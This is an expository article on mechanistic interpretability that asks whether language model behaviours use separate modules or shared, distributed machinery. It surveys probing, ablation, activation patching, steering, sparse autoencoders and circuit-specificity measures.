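# Modular circuits or distributed behaviour in language models

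## How researchers look inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. An automatic training process adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the people who build a model do not choose which of its parts will do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts do by explaining the network's internal computations in terms a person can follow. They have not settled whether different kinds of behaviour use separate parts of the network or share the same ones.

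Four users ask a chat model for the capital of Australia. The first asks directly, and the model answers "Canberra". The second pastes in a page of a novel in which the government sits in Sydney before asking, and the model may well answer "Sydney". The third asks it as a multiple-choice question, and the model answers "C", which refers to Canberra only because of the list of options. The fourth gets "Canberra" and then asks "why did you say that?", and the model gives a sentence or two of reasons. From the outside, these are four different jobs. A separate part of the network might do each job, one shared mechanism might do all four with small switches that change its output, or the work might be spread so widely that no part belongs to any one job. To choose between these possibilities, a researcher needs to know what the parts are and how to connect a part with a job.

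### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set it out, the revision at each layer is a sum:

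new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every part of the network reads from it and writes to it, so parts that work together don't have to be in adjacent layers. For example, a part in layer 3 can pass information to a part in layer 9 even if the layers between don't use it.

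Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then brings over a transformed copy of the information at the positions with high weights. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It maps the vector at that position onto a longer list of hidden units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are the model's coarse parts, called components.

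After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Many experiments track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, because a change that raises both scores equally doesn't affect it.

A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, so it continues the document it is given. If the document is a question, a plausible continuation may be another question. To make a chat model, developers train it further on instructions with good responses and on human preferences between responses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews these methods, among others. The input to a chat model also follows a template, which marks where the user's and the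 assistant's turns begin, but the network still receives a single sequence of tokens. The novel, the exam layout, the request for reasons and the question about Australia all reach it in this form.

### Features, directions and superposition

Components are convenient units, but a single head or block may handle many unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something describable, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a direction in the space of the model's activations. The further the activation vector reaches along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In a well-known precedent from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

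A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get round this limit by letting directions overlap, which they call superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an example small enough to check by hand. They represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. They read a feature from a vector by taking the vector's dot product with that feature's arrow and setting any negative result to zero.

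- If only the first feature is on, the raw readings are 1, −½ and −½. Removing the negatives leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If the first two are on, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The right features show up, at half their true strength.
- If all three are on, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero. No method of reading can tell this state from one in which nothing is on.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions as long as the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks they trained to store five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

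Those were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. How far language models rely on superposition is still in dispute. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both features are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and so do not overlap.

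### Reading a property is not the same as finding its use

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (for example, as a true or false statement), and trains a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract. This result needs checking, because a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which words receive random labels. If a probe does equally well on the control task, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

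Probes cannot show that a model uses the information they recover. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether it does in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the harder versions of the task), but deleting the directions that the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers instead blocked a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by about one point.

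Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the bracket models do use the depth information when they compute where to attend, so "readable but unused" may be too strong even for these models. The models are also tiny, and their task depends on retrieving one token.

A model can also use information that a probe has trouble reading. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found states in the middle layers that influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. It also found states in the final layer that had no influence on the answer, although a probe could read the count from them easily. A linear probe may do poorly because reading the information takes a nonlinear one. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rarely active features that point in opposite directions along a single axis. The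 best linear probe recovers only half the variation in each, while a probe that also cuts off negative values recovers nearly all of it.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from the claim that the activations carry some trace of it to an account of the mechanism that predicts the results of experiments not used to build that account. Probes support claims at the two lowest levels. The claim that the model uses a feature is at the fifth level and requires an intervention.

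### Switching parts off and swapping their states

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model and seeing what breaks. The researcher has to replace the part's output with something. Zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received in training. An average over many inputs is usually safer, but it can fail too. Rai and colleagues give the example of a part whose outputs all lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, where no real output falls. If the model performs worse after an ablation, the cause may therefore be an unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of what the part does.

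Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal states with the corresponding state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one state with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component maps where the landmark matters. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the map leaves out whatever they share, such as the components that process English or detect a question about location. A patching result therefore holds only for the prompts used to produce it, and pairing the English prompt with an Italian one, for example, would give a different map.

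The direction of the swap also matters. Putting a state from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the normal state was necessary for the answer, while putting a normal state into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads can do a job alone, replacing the state of one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both, but a test of sufficiency finds both. If the job needs both heads together, a test of necessity finds both and a test of sufficiency misses both.

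### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

With tools of this kind, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that are causally responsible for a behaviour. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards, asking at each step which heads fed the ones they had already found. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a short procedure:

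1. Some heads notice that "John" has occurred before.
2. Others pass this on, in a form that turns later heads' attention away from "John".
3. The last group, the Name Mover heads, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence would cause more errors if the model relies on detecting duplicate names. The repetition raised the share of wrong names from 0.7% to 23%.

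The same work shows how hard it is to draw a circuit's boundary. When the researchers ablated all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over a job they do not normally do. Someone who started with that ablation might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. The researchers also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. They left the MLP blocks intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task without them. These figures also do not show that the 26 heads serve only this task, which would require separate measures of specificity and consistency.

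The evidence for circuits like this one comes largely from measuring one connection at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether effects measured this way can simply be added together. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, it might move it by a different amount after a change to an earlier head. Patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether this happens, because it never tests the combined states in which the two heads might interact. Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations on the indirect-object circuit. With a Name Mover's output held fixed, changing the head that feeds it altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, but on this connection at least, the effects can be added with little error.

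### Steering along a direction

Patching can also target a single direction instead of a whole component, but this can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) constructs a small network with one unit that varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and another that is connected to the output but normally stays inactive. Patching along the diagonal between the two has the same effect on the output as patching the unit the network actually uses, but it does so by activating a pathway the network does not use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case in a real model, from the indirect-object task, in which patching one direction inside an MLP block cut the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire block changed it by only 8%.

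Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Researchers commonly compute this vector as the average difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and activations on examples that do not. If adding the vector changes the behaviour, this shows that intervening at that point in the model can produce the change, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way. Braun tested the method on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and reports that its effect varies between examples and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Vectors built from differently worded prompts pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from its own tests on two models that when many different vectors have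 the same effect, success with one of them does not show that it represents the concept in question.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Probes and steering vectors start from a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what to find. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the dictionary idle at any moment:

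activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … , with nearly every *z* equal to zero

Each *d* is a candidate feature, and the corresponding *z* is that feature's strength on the current input. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and many names are very specific, such as "DNA sequences" or "legal terms".

A dictionary can have readable names and rebuild activations accurately without matching the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, whose directions or activation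 patterns were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones 0.90. Some directions in the restricted versions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random start, so these versions had some room to learn. Even so, standard scores clearly do not show whether a dictionary matches the model's features or is merely serviceable.

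An imperfect dictionary of features can still make a causal test more precise. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to make two lists of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B, those that a truth probe reads and those to which the model's own "True" or "False" output is most sensitive. Only about 12% of the entries matched. Ablating the shared features flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number used only by the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to rank the features, the gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, so the features used only by the probe also have some effect on the answers.

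Attribution graphs show how such features combine in a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method that replaces the model's MLP blocks with a learned dictionary that imitates what they compute. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the next, and the researchers keep only the most influential. One prompt names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, then opens a bracket with the letter N, and the model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Each path passes through features for its word's initial, and the paths meet at the output.

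The stand-in chose the same next token as the real model on only about half of a set of test prompts from which the researchers had removed the easy cases. For any single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Two systems can reach the same output in different ways, so the researchers also disturb features in the real model and check whether the effects match what the graph predicts, which they mostly do. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* records a July 2025 extension that begins to address this. Each graph describes only one prompt, so the four versions of the question about Australia would yield four graphs, and a researcher would still need a rule for deciding when two of them show the same circuit.

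## What it would mean for a language model to be modular

A rule for deciding when two graphs show the same circuit depends on what counts as a separate part, and researchers use the word "modular" in different ways. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compare the neurons that language models use for 46 tasks. They call the models modular because the models use different neurons for different kinds of tasks, such as social and physical reasoning. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, observe that most neurons in a transformer respond to a mixture of things, so they look for modules in directions that combine several neurons.

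### Three conditions for a module

A module is a part of a network that does one job and that a researcher can change or remove with little effect on other jobs. This definition combines three conditions:

- The job is local: a small share of the network's parts does most of it.
- The parts are specific: they do little else.
- The parts are separable: removing them stops the job and spares the others, or copying their state into another run makes the job happen there.

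Each condition can hold without the other two. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example of a job that is only local, from the psychologist Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats that had learned to tell bright from dark lost the habit only after damage to one region of the cortex, the area striata. But destroying that region also eliminated their habit of running a maze, as did destroying any other region of the same size. The brightness habit is local, but the region is not specific to it, and a surgeon could not remove the whole region without destroying the maze habit too.

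A model might use half its neurons to work out the grammar of each sentence. Those neurons would be specific to grammar, but they would not be local, and removing them would ruin the model's performance on every task that needs grammar. The whole residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, is an example of a state that is only separable. If a researcher copies it from one run into another, the second run gives exactly the first run's answer, but the copied state holds everything the model computed for that answer.

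Redundancy complicates the third condition because other parts can take over a job when the parts that normally do it are removed, as happened with the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Wiring and function

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups of parts and sparse between the groups. It is functionally modular if the groups do different jobs.

The economist Herbert Simon described a looser version of the structural idea, which he called near-decomposability. He imagined a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. An observer can study each room almost as if the others did not exist in the short run, and in the long run needs only each room's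 average temperature to work out its effect on the rest.

Sparse wiring between groups does not guarantee that each group has its own job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. Each group could recognise its own digit alone, and needed only one more fact from the other group, roughly whether the other digit was odd or even. If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually exist, a standard score for structural modularity is

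*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections link the groups. At 0.4, which most researchers would call very modular, about one in nine of the possible connections between them exists. Even at that score the groups specialised only weakly, and they specialised strongly only close to the maximum.

A transformer has little structural modularity, since all its components read from and write to one residual stream. But Simon's criterion concerns the strength of interactions, and two components interact weakly if one writes along directions that the other does not read. Any modules in a transformer would probably have to be separated in this way.

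The best-known functional criteria come from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote about the human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine of them, including speed, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The central one is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. Some of Fodor's criteria, such as innateness, have no obvious counterpart in a network that learns everything in training, but encapsulation does. If a model had an encapsulated recogniser of fiction, a novel set in Sydney would still change the model's answer about Australia even after the user told it to ignore the novel.

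Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a functional module as the set of weights (the adjustable numbers on a network's connections) that the network needs for a given job. To find a module, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that deletes as many weights as possible while the network still does the job. Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps everything else. They want a modular network to use different modules for very different jobs and to reuse a module when the same job recurs.

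The small networks they trained on arithmetic tended to do the first but not the second. One had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, and it learned addition twice. Deleting the first pair's weights from a simple feedforward version cut accuracy on that pair to 20% but left accuracy on the second pair at 94%. The weights were specific to a place in the input rather than to an operation. If language models tend to do the same, a circuit that serves only multiple-choice questions could be a second copy of one the model already uses for open questions.

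### A formula for defaults and overrides

A short formula expresses the modular picture of a model that has a normal answer and sometimes departs from it:

*z*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*O*(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt and *z*(*x*) is the list of logits for the next token. *D*(*x*) is the default, the logits the model produces unless something suppresses them. *O*(*x*) is the override, a computation that changes the default answer. The gate *g*(*x*) is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the override reaches the output. A recogniser elsewhere in the network opens the gate when it detects a trigger (such as a passage from a novel) or a format (such as a list of options).

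Suppose the default gives "Canberra" a logit of 5 and "Sydney" a logit of 2, and the override, scaled by the gate *g*, subtracts 2 from the first and adds 4 to the second. Canberra's lead is then 3 − 6*g*. Canberra leads by 3 when the gate is closed, the answer flips at *g* = ½, and Sydney leads by 3 when the gate is fully open. A model with several triggers would have several gates, and perhaps several overrides. A circuit is trigger-specific if it serves only one trigger and the model does not use it when that trigger is absent.

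The request for reasons comes after the answer, so answering it requires a separate explainer, *E*. If *E* has only the text, the explanation is *E*(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the written answer. If *E* also has access to what happened inside the model, the explanation is *E*(*x*, *y*, *g*). A transformer allows either, because attention heads can retrieve internal states from earlier tokens while the model writes its explanation.

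The formula alone fits any model, because a researcher can call the logits for the plain question *D*, set *g* to 1 whenever the novel is present, and define *O* as whatever difference the novel makes to the logits. The formula is informative about the network only if its terms correspond to parts that behave as it implies when someone intervenes on them. Closing the gate inside the network should make the model answer "Canberra" again with the novel still in the prompt, and opening it should make the model answer "Sydney" without the novel.

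*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) states this requirement in general form. It starts with a translation from the network's states and interventions to those of a simpler model. The network implements the simpler model if intervening on the network and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler model.

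The translation itself needs limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without them a suitable translation always exists. It also shows that complex learned translations can match a network to an algorithm even when the network does not solve the task. A gate that consists of one head or one direction is therefore much better evidence for the formula than one that appears only after a complex learned translation.

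Adding the default and the override, as the formula does, is also an assumption. The model might retrieve its memory of Canberra and the novel's effect might outweigh it, or the novel might prevent the model from retrieving that memory at all. In the second case, cancelling the override at the output would not restore the default, because the model never computed it.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

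If the model has separate modules, the default, the overrides, the recognisers and the explainer all use different parts of the network. If it has shared machinery under small gates, one large computation serves several jobs and the gates change how the model uses it. For example, the same heads might copy "Sydney" from the novel and "C" from the list of options. If the computation is distributed, a trigger slightly changes what many parts do, no small set of parts accounts for most of the effect, and nothing in the network corresponds to *g*.

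Ablation and patching can help tell these apart. Researchers can also train the model to give the same altered answer in response to a new trigger, such as a code word, and see whether it uses the old circuit. They can also force the gate open so that the model answers "Sydney" to the plain question, then ask it why.

| Test | Separate modules | Shared machinery under small gates | Distributed computation |
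|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing an override stops it and spares the default and the other overrides | Removing a gate stops one override; removing the shared machinery damages many behaviours | Small removals have small effects on many behaviours |
| Patching | Copying the state of a few parts from a triggered run reproduces the override | Copying a gate's state is enough, and the same later parts respond to different gates | The answer changes only after the researcher copies much of the network's state |
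| New trigger with the same effect | The new trigger works through new parts and survives removal of the old circuit | The new trigger has its own gate but stops working without the shared machinery | The two triggers affect overlapping parts, with no clear dividing line |
| Explanation after a researcher alters the decision | The explanation fits the written answer and does not reflect the alteration | The explanation changes with the gate, even if the written answer stays the same | The explanation changes by degrees as the researcher alters more of the state |

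The explanation test needs a control, because a model can often justify whatever answer is already in the text. A researcher can compare two conversations with identical text, one where the model wrote "Sydney" because an intervention opened the gate, and one where the researcher typed "Sydney" as the model's answer. An explainer that works only from the text gives the same reasons in both. If the reasons differ, something beyond the text affected them, but the researcher still has to check that the intervention didn't just disrupt the model.

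The new-trigger test has its own weakness, because training can produce separate parts for a single job, as it did with the two adders in Csordás and colleagues' network. Different hypotheses may also fit different behaviours of the same model.

### The argument from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could not form new long-term memories, but could still repeat six digits in order. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but formed long-term memories normally. The opposite pattern of deficits is a double dissociation, and it told against the prevailing view that every long-term memory has to pass through short-term memory first. From Davies's account, the argument for separate modules runs roughly as follows:

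1. One kind of damage impairs task B and spares task A.
2. Another kind impairs task A and spares task B.
3. Damage removes parts without adding new ones, and the remaining parts work as before.
4. Both brains had the same organisation before the damage.
5. Different amounts of damage to a single shared resource would not produce this pattern.
6. Separate parts for the two tasks are therefore the best explanation.

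The first premise alone proves little, because B may be the harder task. The second is meant to rule this out. The fourth is easy to satisfy in language models, because a researcher can damage two copies of the same network. The third is less secure, because other heads took over the Name Movers' function.

The fifth premise can fail even when each patient does better on a different task. Suppose tasks A and B depend on one resource. Performance on A holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. A patient who has lost 30% of the resource might score 95 on A and 70 on B, and a patient who has lost 80% might score 5 and 20. The first patient does better on A than on B, and the second does better on B than on A, but the second scores lower than the first on both tasks, as expected from greater damage to a single system. The psychologist Tim Shallice's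 remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task, requiring the first to outscore the second on A and the second to outscore the first on B.

Even a pattern that passes this test can come from a network without a module for either task. The psychologist David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), one set of connections leads from a word's spelling towards its meaning, and a "clean-up" layer then refines the meaning. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, so reading them relies more on the clean-up layer, while reading abstract words relies more on the connections from the spelling. Cutting connections from the spelling mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up layer mainly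 impaired concrete words. Two patients show a similar contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

In Plaut's network, both kinds of word pass through both sets of connections. Different random lesions at the same site also had different effects, and lesions at either site could produce either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes the apparent double dissociations in another network, which has only one route, to this kind of variation. If performance after damage follows a bell curve, a researcher who picks cases from both tails will find opposite deficits.

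Bullinaria replies that chance effects of this kind are a feature of small networks, where one unit can contribute so much to the output that it acts as a module. In simulations he ran with Nick Chater, the double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks became larger and more distributed. But he acknowledges that general damage to a distributed network can still produce a strong double dissociation between rare words with regular pronunciations and common words with irregular ones. He thinks the only disagreement about Plaut's result is whether the two damaged sites should be called "modules", and suggests, half seriously, that everyone stop using the word.

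Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed the inference to be conclusive. A double dissociation can favour one theory over another without proving it, as other scientific evidence does. Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general method, and would judge each case on its merits.

For language models, Plaut's network weakens the conclusion but leaves the method useful. The lesions revealed a real difference between the two sites, since each mattered more for one kind of word, but they did not show that either site handled only one kind. Language model researchers can also address the bell-curve problem directly, by ablating hundreds of random sets of parts, equal in size to the set they chose, and checking whether the chosen set has an unusual effect.

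### Distributed does not mean entangled

Whether a double dissociation appears also depends on the units a researcher removes. Take two signals, *a* and *b*, that serve different jobs, and two neurons that carry mixtures of them:

first neuron = (*a* + *b*)/√2  second neuron = (*a* − *b*)/√2

Both neurons respond to both signals, so switching off either one damages both jobs. But the sum of the two activations divided by √2 is exactly *a*, and their difference divided by √2 is exactly *b*. A researcher can therefore remove the direction that carries *a* without changing *b*. The same can be true when thousands of neurons each carry a little of both signals.

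Saha and colleagues use this kind of case to distinguish distributed jobs from entangled ones. A job is distributed over neurons if many neurons take part in it. Two jobs are entangled if a researcher cannot disrupt one without disrupting the other, whichever directions they remove. A distributed job need not be entangled with others, and in one of their networks removing subspaces (sets of directions) produced a double dissociation where removing neurons did not. Something similar can hold for attention heads. In a small language model, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found pieces of the weights that each have a recognisable role but span several heads.

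The distributed hypothesis is therefore hard to establish. Even if researchers find no module among neurons or heads, there may still be one among directions. But a search through all possible directions is much more likely to find a separation by chance, so any separation it finds needs to be tested on examples not used in the search.

### Where one circuit ends

Even if a model has circuits, it may not be obvious which parts belong to them. Simon would draw the boundary where interactions become weak, but someone has to decide how weak. In chemistry this is easy because the bonds within a molecule are roughly ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between molecules, so a wide range of thresholds gives the same molecules. In a language model, the effects of individual parts may fade gradually, in which case a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

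The boundary also depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers usually begin the search for a mechanism by choosing a phenomenon. "Answers 'Sydney'", "follows the text in the prompt" and "answers questions about capitals" all describe what the model does in the second user's conversation, and each could lead to a different circuit.

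A common check is to remove everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. This can miss parts that cancel out. If one outside head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves it unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter standard. They look for pieces of the weights such that, on any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces changes the output little, and they search for the combinations that change it most.

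Different circuits may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a circuit-finding algorithm found different sets of connections for different inputs, but the sets were interchangeable. It calls this "phantom specialization", because the model appears to have a special circuit for each kind of input when the algorithm has only picked different members of a set of equivalent circuits. Two triggers with different lists of parts may therefore still share a mechanism. Researchers can check this by swapping the circuits. If the circuit they found for the novel works equally well for another trigger, it is not specific to the novel.

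## Testing whether a circuit belongs to one task

A circuit can matter for a task without being specific to it. If part of a model does something that every prompt requires, such as turning tokens into a form that later layers can use, removing it will damage performance on addition and every other task. Researchers usually check that the model needs a circuit for a task and that the circuit can do the task alone, but neither check shows whether other tasks also need the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two measures and apply them to six tasks.

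### Four measures

A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when researchers switch off everything outside it.

A circuit is necessary if the model does worse without it. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set from outside it, matched in size and in the types of part it contains:

*necessity* = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

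A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from one example of the task to the next. For each example *i*, Li and Subramani collect the parts with the largest estimated effects, usually the top 10%, into a set *C*ᵢ. The task circuit *S* contains every part that appears in at least half of these sets. Then

*reuse* = average over all examples of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

where the bars count the parts in a set. Suppose three examples give {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Parts a, b and c each appear at least twice, so they form the task circuit. They cover three quarters of the first two sets and half of the third, which makes reuse 67%.

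A circuit is specific if it matters more for its own task than other tasks' circuits do. For a task *A*, the specificity gap is

*gap* = drop in accuracy on *A* without *A*'s circuit − average drop in accuracy on *A* without another task's circuit

The following numbers are invented. They describe a model that can add and can name capital cities, with two circuits of equal size.

| Parts removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on capitals |
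|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random set of the same size | 95% | 95% |
| Addition circuit | 30% | 75% |
| Capitals circuit | 75% | 70% |

Both circuits pass the necessity test, with scores of 0.65 for addition and 0.25 for capitals. Addition loses 70 points without its own circuit and 25 without the capitals circuit, a gap of 45 points. Capitals loses 30 points without its own circuit and 25 without the addition circuit, a gap of only 5 points, so naming capitals depends almost as much on the addition circuit as on its own.

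The gap compares numbers within a column, so it can mislead. If removing the capitals circuit also reduced addition to zero, the gap for addition would fall to −30 points even though the addition circuit had not changed. It therefore helps to read along the rows as well, to see how much removing one circuit harms each task.

Researchers can also compare two circuits without removing anything. The Jaccard index is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either:

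*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap score is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 20 parts that share 10 score 10/30, or 0.33. Large circuits overlap by chance, so a raw score should be compared with the overlap expected from random selections. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) keeps this baseline low by comparing only the top √*N* of a model's *N* heads, so that two random selections share about one head.

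### Components recur, neurons do not

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions. Their five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples to build each circuit and 200 others to measure its accuracy. They built one set of circuits from components, of which each model has 234 to 1,188, and another from MLP neurons, of which each model has roughly 229,000 to 350,000.

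Patching that many neurons one at a time would take too long, so the researchers used two attribution methods that estimate the effect of every part at once. Both methods compare a normal prompt with an altered one that has a different answer. For each part, they multiply the change in its activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the right answer's score to that activation. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. RelP computes it under modified rules that treat some of the network's operations as fixed.

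| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. A model loses about as much accuracy on addition when the researchers remove the circuit for science questions as when they remove the circuit for addition. The neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons that recur across a task make up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt. A neuron circuit for addition therefore describes only a small, shared part of what the model does on any one sum. The researchers removed circuits by setting their outputs to zero, and replacing the outputs with averages gave the same pattern.

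The component result partly reflects how few MLP blocks there are and how much each one does. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so its top 10% is 24 components. Nearly all of the 24 that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, so its circuits for any two tasks must share most of their components. A model without most of its MLP blocks can do very little, whichever task the circuit came from. But the gap is also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, between −0.6 and 2.7 points under EAP-IG. These models have many more heads, and their circuits for different tasks share slightly under half of their combined components.

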